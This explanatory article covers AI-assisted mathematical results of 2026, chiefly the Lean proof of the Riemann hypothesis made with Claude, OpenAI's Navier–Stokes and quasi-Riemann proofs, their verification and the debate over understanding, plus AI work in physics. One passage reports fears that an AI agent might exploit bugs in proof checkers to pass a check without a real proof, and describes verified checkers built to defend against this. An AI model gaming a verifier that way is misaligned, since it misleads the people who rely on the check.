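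Mathematicians can also try to prove that some share of the zeros lies on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Until August 2026, the best proven share was slightly more than 5/12, or about 42 per cent. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman used Claude to raise it to slightly more than 2/3.

Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the request to settle the hypothesis. Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them, and Alpöge and Furman checked them. Another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean version that passes the comparator tool's checks.

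Part of the argument concerns pair correlation, which describes how the zeros are spaced relative to one another. Hugh Montgomery studied this in the 1970s assuming the Riemann hypothesis was true, but the new proof does not need that assumption. Ye has since found another proof based on two older papers and asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude.

Even raising the share to 100 per cent in this sense would not have proved the hypothesis, because infinitely many zeros could still lie off the line. Similarly, there are infinitely many square numbers, although they make up 0 per cent of all whole numbers.

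### When a fluid blows up

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at the company directed 10,000 autonomous agents running on a model unavailable to the public. The work took 88 hours, or about a century of combined agent time if every agent ran throughout, and the proof is 166 pages long.

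For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (resistance to flowing), and f any outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can squeeze a whirl into a smaller and faster one. The viscosity term smooths out differences in speed. The prize question is, roughly, whether viscosity always keeps an initially smooth flow smooth, or whether the flow can blow up, meaning its velocity grows without limit at some point within a finite time.

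A much simpler equation shows how that can happen. If a quantity y grows at a rate equal to its own square, dy/dt = y², and starts at 1, then y = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 1/2 and 10 at t = 0.9, and becomes infinite at t = 1. Adding a kind of friction changes the equation to dy/dt = y² − νy, and y then shrinks toward zero if it starts below ν and blows up if it starts above.

The limited energy of a real fluid doesn't prevent a blow-up in three dimensions. If we shrink a flow that obeys the equations without an outside force by a factor of λ and make it λ times faster, the new flow obeys them too. Energy is proportional to speed squared times volume, so it changes by a factor of λ²/λ³ = 1/λ. A small enough flow can therefore be as fast as we like with very little energy. In two dimensions the energy doesn't change, because the factor is λ²/λ² = 1, and mathematicians proved long ago that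 two-dimensional flows never blow up.

OpenAI's proof uses an outside force. The force in such a proof must stay smooth and finite, so it can't push the fluid infinitely hard, but a mathematician can choose how it acts at each place and moment to steer the fluid towards a blow-up. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers the same day on other fluid equations that break down under a smooth outside force, and that the two sides quarrelled over the work.

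The official description of the prize problem, by Charles Fefferman, explicitly allows a proof that flows can break down to use an outside force, as long as the force is smooth and fades quickly with distance and time. A proof that flows stay smooth only has to cover fluids without an outside force. By Fefferman's description, OpenAI's agents answered the question. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof has passed a check in Lean.

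On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations with no external force (f = 0). Understanding AI correctly calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. The prize problem allows a force of zero, so an unforced blow-up also solves the forced problem, whereas a forced blow-up does not show whether one can occur without a force.

Their proof relies in part on a numerical certificate, a set of computed bounds. In a typical proof of this kind, a computer finds an approximate blow-up, and the mathematicians then show that a true one exists nearby if the error is small enough. Checking such an argument requires the computed bounds as well as the paper. The Lean community's endorsement the following day covered only the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

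### Hundreds of results in a day

In early October, OpenAI published so many results at once that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter counts 706 significant results, while OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), covers 722 manuscripts. The numbers may differ because one counts results and the other documents. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, The Next Web reports. An expert reading one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to read them all.

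The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is the claim that for some fixed number θ below 1, the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than θ. The Riemann hypothesis is the case θ = 1/2. Before 2026, nobody had proved such a bound for any θ below 1. Mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows, so they could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the line where the real part is 1.

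OpenAI's preprint of 30 September proves the statement for θ = 7/8, and a further preprint followed on 5 October. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 7/8 result means that the estimated number of primes up to 10^24 is off by at most about 10^21. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes in that range, so the error could still be around 5 per cent. The full hypothesis would limit the error to 10^12, a billion times smaller.

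*Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) uses a different argument and reaches only θ = 599/600, a far weaker bound on the primes. That would still have been a sensation before October. Alpöge's proof made both results obsolete within two months. It implies that their conclusions are true, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI's argument for 7/8 is correct.

### How Alpöge's proof works

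Alpöge announced his proof in a four-page note on his website. thezvi quotes much of the note in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He reports that the note's timeline begins on 6 October, with an OpenAI announcement about a method of the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and ends on 16 November, when Alpöge and Claude reached the generalised hypothesis.

In 1969 Stepanov found a new way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields. In that setting, the hypothesis limits how many points a curve can have over a finite number system. Suppose the curve has N points. Stepanov constructed a function that is not zero everywhere, but is zero at each of the N points with multiplicity at least m. For example, the polynomial (x − 3)² is zero at x = 3 with multiplicity 2. If the function can have at most D zeros in total, counted with multiplicity, then

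N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

With D = 10,000 and m = 100, the curve can have at most 100 points. For a given D, a higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound.

Stepanov took derivatives to show that a function has a high multiplicity at a point. The derivative of (x − 3)² is 2(x − 3), which is also zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for this step.

Divisibility can play a similar role. A whole number smaller than a million that is divisible by 2^20 must be zero, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be.

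A simpler case led Alpöge and Claude to the chain of theta lifts. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first uses the chains to show that a weighted sum over primes, minus its expected value, stays below x^(1/2+9ε), where ε can be as small as we like. The proof needs this bound only on certain stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, but there must be such stretches however far out we go. It needs only an upper bound, so the sum may fall any amount below its expected value.

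The next step rules out zeros to the right of the critical line. The Mellin transform, a standard tool, turns the sum over primes into a function of a complex variable. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would give this function a pole, a point where it becomes infinite. But such a pole would force the sum above its limit somewhere on one of the stretches, so no such zero can exist.

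The last step uses a symmetry that Riemann already knew. If ρ is a non-trivial zero, so is 1 − ρ. A zero with real part 0.3 would therefore come with another with real part 0.7, which the previous step has excluded. So all the non-trivial zeros must lie on the critical line. Nearly all the difficulty is in the limit on the sum over primes, because the other steps use well-understood methods.

### Checking 17 million lines

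Alpöge released only the Lean code because he considered the written version unreadable. The machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 520 days to read at a page a minute for eight hours a day. The code has some 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and found no comments.

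The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which gave outsiders a reason to be suspicious of the timing. Alpöge says the cynical interpretation is false.

Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The non-profit Lean FRO, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. Volunteers used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, and both tools found an exact match.

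Other volunteers checked the reasoning. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* a separate nanoda run at the University of Waterloo, which checked 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors.

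Bugs in the proof checkers themselves were a more serious worry than a year earlier. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that people had found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some feared that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner has never seen an agent try this unless asked to.

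His answer was a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof relies on set theory, so a contradiction in set theory could undermine it, but would also undermine most of mathematics. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof, as did a similar checker called con-ron.

On 22 November a few of the longest checks were still running. Maier notes that they included a run of Lean's own kernel over the complete exported proof, although the kernel had already accepted each file separately. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein's run of the comparator tool on this version finished the next day after five hours, and all six kernels he used accepted it.

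This settled more than checking the long version would have, because Sernau's theorems match Alpöge's word for word, so they are true even if someone later finds a mistake in the original 17 million lines. The result could now be wrong only if every checker had the same kind of bug, or if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function contained an error that number theorists have missed.

### What else the proof covers

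Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the code proves four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions. These have the form

L(s, χ) = χ(1)/1^s + χ(2)/2^s + χ(3)/3^s + …

where the values of χ repeat after a fixed number of terms. With the right choices of χ, mathematicians can use these functions to count primes by their remainders. Apart from 2 and 5, for example, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each ending gets about a quarter of the primes. The generalised Riemann hypothesis limits how uneven the four groups can be.

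This version matters because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming it. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is fast, but he could guarantee a correct answer only by assuming the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and the guarantee no longer depends on that assumption.

Volunteers have also combined the proof with earlier Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, which concerns the sum σ(n) of all the numbers that divide n. For every n above 5,040,

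σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, just below the limit of about 39,877. Guy Robin showed in 1984 that this inequality is true for every such n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that the combined proof passed a full comparator run.

The name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" often refers to much larger families of functions, which Alpöge's theorems don't cover. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain number fields, which are number systems larger than the fractions. Root.cz reports that the code compiles, but it uses three extra axioms in place of theorems from the literature. Someone still has to check that these axioms match the published theorems, so the extension is less well established than Alpöge's result.

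### Can anyone read it?

Maier wrote in November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. In a footnote to his note, Alpöge admits that he is not an expert on the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

Others didn't wait for him. Within two days, Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It shows in conventional mathematical language that the hypothesis follows from the limit on the sum over primes, then reduces that limit to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a shorter derivation but also leaves out the proof of the crucial arithmetic estimate.

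According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to turn the Lean code for the whole proof into an article within a few days. Slijepčević believes the article was the first written account of the entire argument, and considers its clearer logical structure more important than the translation itself. Two other groups have published longer accounts.

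| Version | Length | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17 million lines | Complete; several independent checkers accept it |
| Sernau's compact Lean code | 76,000 lines | Complete; six kernels accept it |
| Sernau's readable Lean code | 300,000 lines | Complete; Sutherland has checked it |
| Guide by Rubinstein | 265 pages | Thirteen statements unproved |
| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | Written largely with AI; no full human review |
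| Account by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | Written largely with AI; no full human review |
| Derivation by Holtz | Short | Key estimate not proved |

The long written accounts are less reliable than the code they explain, because Lean can't check ordinary prose. An AI that turns code into English may leave out a condition or give the wrong reason for a step. The theorem would still be true, but the mistake could mislead a mathematician who tried to use the method elsewhere. The short derivations are easier to check, but they assume the part that was hardest to prove.

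The most prominent claim that the proof is wrong came from Jennifer Nielsen, who wrote on 23 November that the code "does not prove Riemann" and posted a preprint with her reasons. Singal recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale* how accounts with large followings spread her claims, with help from the AI critic Gary Marcus. Root.cz reports that by the end of November readers had raised minor objections to terminology and technical details, but nobody had documented a serious error.

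None of this was enough for the Clay Mathematics Institute to award its prize. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Under the prize rules, the institute will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

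The same rules apply to the Navier–Stokes problem. Even if a journal had published either proof in December 2026, the institute could not consider it for a prize before December 2028. The Poincaré conjecture is the only Millennium problem to have gone through this process so far. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years filling in the details without Lean. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he declined it.

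## Have these proofs changed how mathematicians think?

Nearly all mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they never valued it only for the answer. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained its appeal in a March 2026 interview. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports him saying that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before.

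David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that solving a big conjecture used to be proof that the solver had come up with a new concept. Universities could therefore reward theorems and trust that the concepts would come with them. He believes AI has broken that link. If he is right, we would have to examine a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to know whether it contained new mathematics.

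Specialists had a fairly definite idea of the connection they hoped to find. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey published nine months before Alpöge's proof, describes André Weil's comparison of the problem to the Rosetta Stone, which carries one text in three scripts. The Greek text, which scholars could read, stood for Riemann's work on surfaces. The middle text stood for curves over finite number systems, where Weil himself proved a version of the hypothesis. The hieroglyphs stood for the whole numbers. Anyone who learned to read the hieroglyphs could apply Weil's kind of argument to the primes.

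### What readers have found so far

OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis came with a 199-page paper written by AI, so mathematicians could start reading in October, and they found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with much of it, but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put it together. That would place the proof at the lowest level of discovery.

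Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard, a Fields medallist, thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was theory building and how much was existing technique. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, said mathematicians knew that the proof was correct but didn't know what the proof was. All three spoke within days of the announcement, when there was little to read except code.

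More recently, Rubinstein has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, which draw on established subjects. According to Root.cz, they connect the primes with elliptic curves, theta functions and complex multiplication, an extra symmetry that some elliptic curves have.

Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, covers the other part of the argument in her note of 2 December. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the note as six pages long and based entirely on results in the literature before 20 November. Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She gives the value at j⁴ a weight of 4j³, which for large j is close to the distance to the next fourth power, so each sample represents the numbers she skips. If the weighted samples stay below a certain limit on average,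 the Riemann hypothesis follows.

This half of the argument therefore needs no new theory, although arranging it took some ingenuity. If the proof contains a new concept, it must be in the half that Holtz leaves out, which shows that the sum stays below the limit. MeteoWeb reports that this second half relies on Claude's long chain of theta lifts and adapts ideas from the Weil conjectures, which extend Weil's result from curves to higher-dimensional shapes.

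In Weil's terms, Alpöge and Claude carried an argument from the middle text to the hieroglyphs. Mathematicians already saw a connection between the two areas and had wanted to make this translation for some eighty years, but nobody had succeeded. For now, the proof most plausibly makes a new connection out of known parts, which would partly match what Tao expected but would not be a new type of mathematics. That assessment could change once people have checked a full written account of the hard half.

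Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Understanding AI reported that mathematicians were still reading it. If the draft is correct, they could compare it with Claude's work to see whether Masullo needed concepts that Claude did not.

### Understanding as the product

Several critics of the AI proofs draw on William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In a 1994 essay, he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He thought that measuring progress in theorems was a bit like printing out the first 10,000 primes. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "what we are producing is human understanding."

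Thurston applied this standard even to the most famous results. Bessis reprints his reply to an undergraduate on the website MathOverflow, in which Thurston asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture mattered. He thought they were important mainly because attempts to prove them had led to mathematics that increased people's understanding. By that standard, much of the Riemann hypothesis's value came before anyone proved it, and a proof with no ideas that people could use elsewhere would add little.

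Bessis made his name by solving a classical problem about reflection groups, which describe certain kinds of symmetry. But he is prouder of two definitions in an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He later used one of them as the "magic ingredient" in his solution. With the right definitions, he says, the rest followed more or less naturally. Scholze also cares most about definitions, but he says nobody finds the right ones by pure thought. Mathematicians have to find problems on which they can make progress only by isolating a new concept. If AI solves those problems first, people may lose the chance to find the concepts.

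Some evidence from early 2026 suggested that AI systems didn't make up for this. In February a team of eleven mathematicians published ten research-level questions under the name First Proof. By Daniel Litt's count, AI systems together solved between six and eight of them. Litt noticed that human authors often invent useful objects and terms while writing a solution, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". Collas wrote in August that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making, though he wouldn't bet against one learning to. Even then, he argued, someone would have to recognise a good definition.

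Tao has been making a related argument to his colleagues. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he urged them to discuss the goals and values of their field, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). By October he was blunter, saying in a lecture that blindly optimising problem solving was now actively harming mathematics, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but aren't their destination. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* lists what he thinks people gain by slowly working out a proof themselves, such as expertise, new research directions and a record of instructive dead ends.

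OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof made these worries concrete. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians complained about the 166-page paper, though few doubted the result, because the Lean code had compiled. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine or how the idea connects to anything else. He thought it might still advance the field after serious rewriting. Maynard had found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the paper.

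People had wanted more than a yes-or-no answer to the problem. Tristan Buckmaster hoped that deeper insight into the equations would give researchers new tools for complicated flows, which could improve models of turbulence. He was hardly neutral, since OpenAI had announced its solution when he and Alpöge were close to their own. But he admitted that their September paper, which also relied heavily on AI, wasn't very well written either. Some of the trouble came from haste on both sides, and rushed writing is easier to fix than a proof with no ideas in it.

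On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a statement deploring "misaligned goals" between AI companies and the mathematics community. Maynard and Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne both signed it. Maynard told NPR that the episode could have shown how well humans and AI work together. He blamed the people involved, not the technology, for turning it into a "scrappy, messy battle".

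OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent advisory group, which includes Hairer, to help it review and publicise new results. The group could persuade OpenAI to write for human readers, but it has no say in how fast the company pursues new results, so it can't limit the output to what those readers can absorb. About two weeks later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

The Navier–Stokes paper may have a more serious defect. According to a preprint covered by The Indian Express, OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the paper's argument. If so, the theorem may still be true, but the mathematicians who worked through the paper's 166 pages were studying an argument that no computer had checked.

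Some critics go further and deny that such proofs are mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares this to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison works if the whole point of mathematics is the work of finding a proof. But mathematicians also wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, partly because so many theorems depended on it, and an AI proof is a good way to find out.

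### Proof first, explanation later

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, also tells his students that understanding is the goal, yet he defended Alpöge. Hindustan Times reports that he now considers a proof and the understanding of it "two quite different things". Borrowing Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, and the work on the hypothesis could now begin. Brian Conrad of Stanford University disagreed, calling it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

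History gives Calegari some support, and the best precedent is closely related to the new proof. Weil proved his version of the Riemann hypothesis in the 1940s with methods from algebraic geometry. Stepanov and Enrico Bombieri later found a proof that needs only elementary properties of polynomials, which Lichtman (2020) notes has since been shortened to five pages. Alpöge and Claude modeled their proof on Stepanov's method, so they were helped with the primes by a simpler argument that came decades after Weil's.

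Mathematicians have also worked with human proofs that hardly anyone could fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, and its proof fills thousands of pages in hundreds of articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with well over a thousand further pages. Other mathematicians relied on the theorem in the meantime.

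Thomas Hales had a harder time with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they couldn't certify all of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which took about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

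The four-colour theorem suggests that an explanation doesn't always follow a proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and had a computer check them. Other mathematicians cut the number to 633 in the 1990s, but half a century after the original proof, nobody has found one that a person could check by hand. A long list of cases may have nothing more to explain, unlike Weil's proof, which had concepts that others could refine.

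Alpöge expects his proof to follow the same course as Weil's. He has admitted that his code "is full of garbage", and he thinks someone will find a simpler route that makes most of the argument unnecessary. He also says that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy" and that mathematicians find it hard only because they have set up the subject badly. Sernau and colleagues cut the code by more than 99 per cent within a day, which supports the first part of his forecast. The rest is speculation. Changing how mathematicians set up the subject would be a conceptual shift, but nobody has proposed how to do it.

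AI may help with explanation as well as proof. OpenAI's ChatGPT helped Holtz write her note explaining a proof that Anthropic's model had helped to find. Tao has suggested building libraries of rough, automatically generated proofs for people to refine. That would give mathematicians plenty of work, but they would have to choose which proofs were worth refining.

### Signs of a shift

If anything like a paradigm shift has begun in mathematics, the clearest change so far is in which arguments mathematicians accept. The referees of Hales's proof spent years on it and still hesitated. In November 2026, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib took one day to express full confidence in a proof nobody had read.

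Little of this came from ideas in Alpöge's proof, because people had already spent years building Lean and its library. Not everyone is convinced. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, asked in October whether a theorem counts as proven if someone proves it "in the woods" and nobody can understand it. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said in early December that the institute hadn't decided what to do about a prize whose rules predate AI.

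Number theorists have already begun to use the theorem. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev claimed that primes with remainder 3 when divided by 4 outweigh those with remainder 1, if larger primes are given slightly less weight. Other mathematicians later showed that his claim is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for one particular Dirichlet L-function. Alpöge's code covers that function, so Chebyshev was right. In *On the Fujii conjectures*, Neroli (2026) uses the same case to disprove one variant of the claim and prove another, and states three conjectures. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cites individual theorems in the code by name.

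Such papers show how useful the result is, but not that anyone thinks differently. Mathematicians had been deriving consequences from the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, and now those consequences no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Reusing code is even weaker evidence of a change in thinking, because a researcher can build on a formal result without reading its proof. *Linear forms in logarithms of rational numbers* (2026), for example, proves a new theorem in Lean using earlier files, some of which apparently came from OpenAI.

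Stronger evidence comes from people who take an argument apart and rebuild it, as XinHang Ji did with the quasi-Riemann proof. OpenAI's argument depends on a particular number system and uses cubic Gauss sums, which record how cubes are spread among the remainders on division by a prime. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* (Ji, 2026) moves the argument to a different number system and uses fourth powers instead. Ji wanted a shorter and more readable proof, not a better bound. Someone who had only followed the original line by line could hardly have made that change.

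Mathematicians took up the August result about two-thirds of the zeros faster than the others. The paper, Claude (2026), names the model as its author and applies Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem about quadratic expressions. For example, 4xy equals (x + y)² − (x − y)², which has one positive and one negative square. Under the law, any other way of writing 4xy as independent squares will also have one of each. According to the reference list of *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), Lamzouri posted a new proof in September, and in October Knausgård raised the share of zeros known to be both on the critical line and simple (of multiplicity 1) from 66.7 to 67.35 per cent.

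Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November then superseded all of these results. Hung Bui and Roger Heath-Brown had shown in 2013 that if the hypothesis is true, at least 19/27 of the zeros, or about 70.4 per cent, are simple. Alpöge's proof made their result unconditional, and it was stronger than the new ones. When AI results replace one another this quickly, mathematicians may drop a promising idea before they learn what else they can use it for.

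| Sign | State in early December 2026 | When people could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Others use the theorem | Several papers, including Neroli's | Now |
| Others rebuild or simplify the argument | Done for the August result and for quasi-Riemann; under way for Riemann | Now |
| The method solves further problems in number theory | Axiom Math's extension, which still needs checking | Within months |
| Mathematicians name and define a new concept from the proof | Holtz's "fourth-power criterion", a new test built from known results | Within a few years |
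| Other fields use the concept | No reported case | After several years |
| Textbooks and research programmes depend on it | Too early | After a decade or more |

The last rows may take even longer, because a good new concept can look poor at first. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's older system. Astronomers at the time couldn't have identified the better idea by comparing predictions, just as mathematicians now can't use a proof checker to identify better concepts.

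Mathlib may be the best place to look for an early sign of change. Its maintainers have no reason to add a definition that only one proof needs. If a definition that first appeared in Alpöge's code entered Mathlib because mathematicians wanted it for other problems, that would be good evidence that the proof had begun to change how they work.

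## How far has AI come in physics, and who could confirm a discovery?

In February 2026, nine months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI's models surprised physicists with a smaller result, proposing and proving a formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force inside atomic nuclei. In Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, Alex Lupsasca, a physicist on leave from Vanderbilt University to work for OpenAI, called it "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI".

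Physicists predict what happens when gluons collide by calculating an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether it spins like a right-handed or left-handed screw. Physicists often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus.

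The usual argument relies on counting. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarisation, a kind of arrow, and the calculation has to pair every arrow with another arrow or with a momentum. Physicists can choose the arrows so that pairing any two gives zero. Every arrow must then be paired with a momentum, but at most n − 2 momenta are available, so the total is zero.

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues describe a gap in this argument in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). The convenient choice of arrows fails when the momenta partly line up, in an arrangement called half-collinear. This requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a mathematical spacetime called Klein space, with two dimensions of time and two of space, so it can't happen in a real collision. Physicists study such cases because an unexpectedly simple answer may point to a better way to formulate the theory.

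Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger already suspected that these amplitudes weren't zero. Guevara had worked out an expression for them, but it was extremely complicated, with 32 terms for just six gluons, and the three of them couldn't simplify it. ChatGPT had been no help when they tried it in spring 2025. Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, then invited him to bring the problem to OpenAI. For the case of one gluon decaying into all the others, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simple product:

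A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Each s and t is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta, so each factor is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the whole amplitude. The amplitude for six gluons has only four factors.

The formula was a guess that extended the pattern from small cases. A more powerful internal model ran for 12 hours and proved it for any number of gluons. The four physicists then spent a week analyzing the proof, checking it by hand and writing the paper. They also confirmed that the formula behaves as it must when the energy of one gluon approaches zero. Strominger said they might have found the trick themselves the next day, or never.

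In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explained why such amplitudes generally vanish and noted the half-collinear exception. But this is problem solving within an accepted theory. The formula follows from the equations for gluons, so physicists could check it without a measurement, much as mathematicians check a theorem.

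In *Some HEP-TH News*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit describes a challenge to AI companies to calculate a particular amplitude to nine loops. Each loop adds a further correction and makes the calculation much harder. Claude did it with one or two thousand dollars' worth of computing, and Lance Dixon, a specialist who had his own ways of testing the answer, validated it. Woit thinks Claude used known methods.

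Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and his fellow physicist Francesco Zamponi were puzzled by a result about jamming, the moment when loose grains pack so tightly that they become rigid. Two numbers, a and b, describe the gaps between the grains and the forces where they touch. Since 2014 every computation had given a + b = 1, and researchers wondered whether an undiscovered principle of physics explained it. Lrytas' *Dešimtmetį mokslininkus gluminęs galvosūkis pagaliau išspręstas* (2026) reports that Claude found the key idea for a proof after about 40 prompts. The physicists caught mistakes in Claude's early version. The equations they already had were enough to explain the result, without a new principle.

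Nathaniel Craig's work in October addressed a more fundamental problem. Physicists often calculate with the strong force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, but for fifty years they have struggled to do this for the weak force, which treats left- and right-handed particles differently. Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* reports that Craig, who was spending a year at OpenAI, proposed a way to extend a partial solution from 1998, and that GPT-6 Astra led the proof. If the 123-page argument is correct, it puts the existing theory on firmer mathematical ground but doesn't replace it.

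### What the tests measure

These cases are successes that someone chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often AI gets physics right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. They asked the specialists for the hardest problems with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. Without AI, a leading specialist could typically solve one in a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer.

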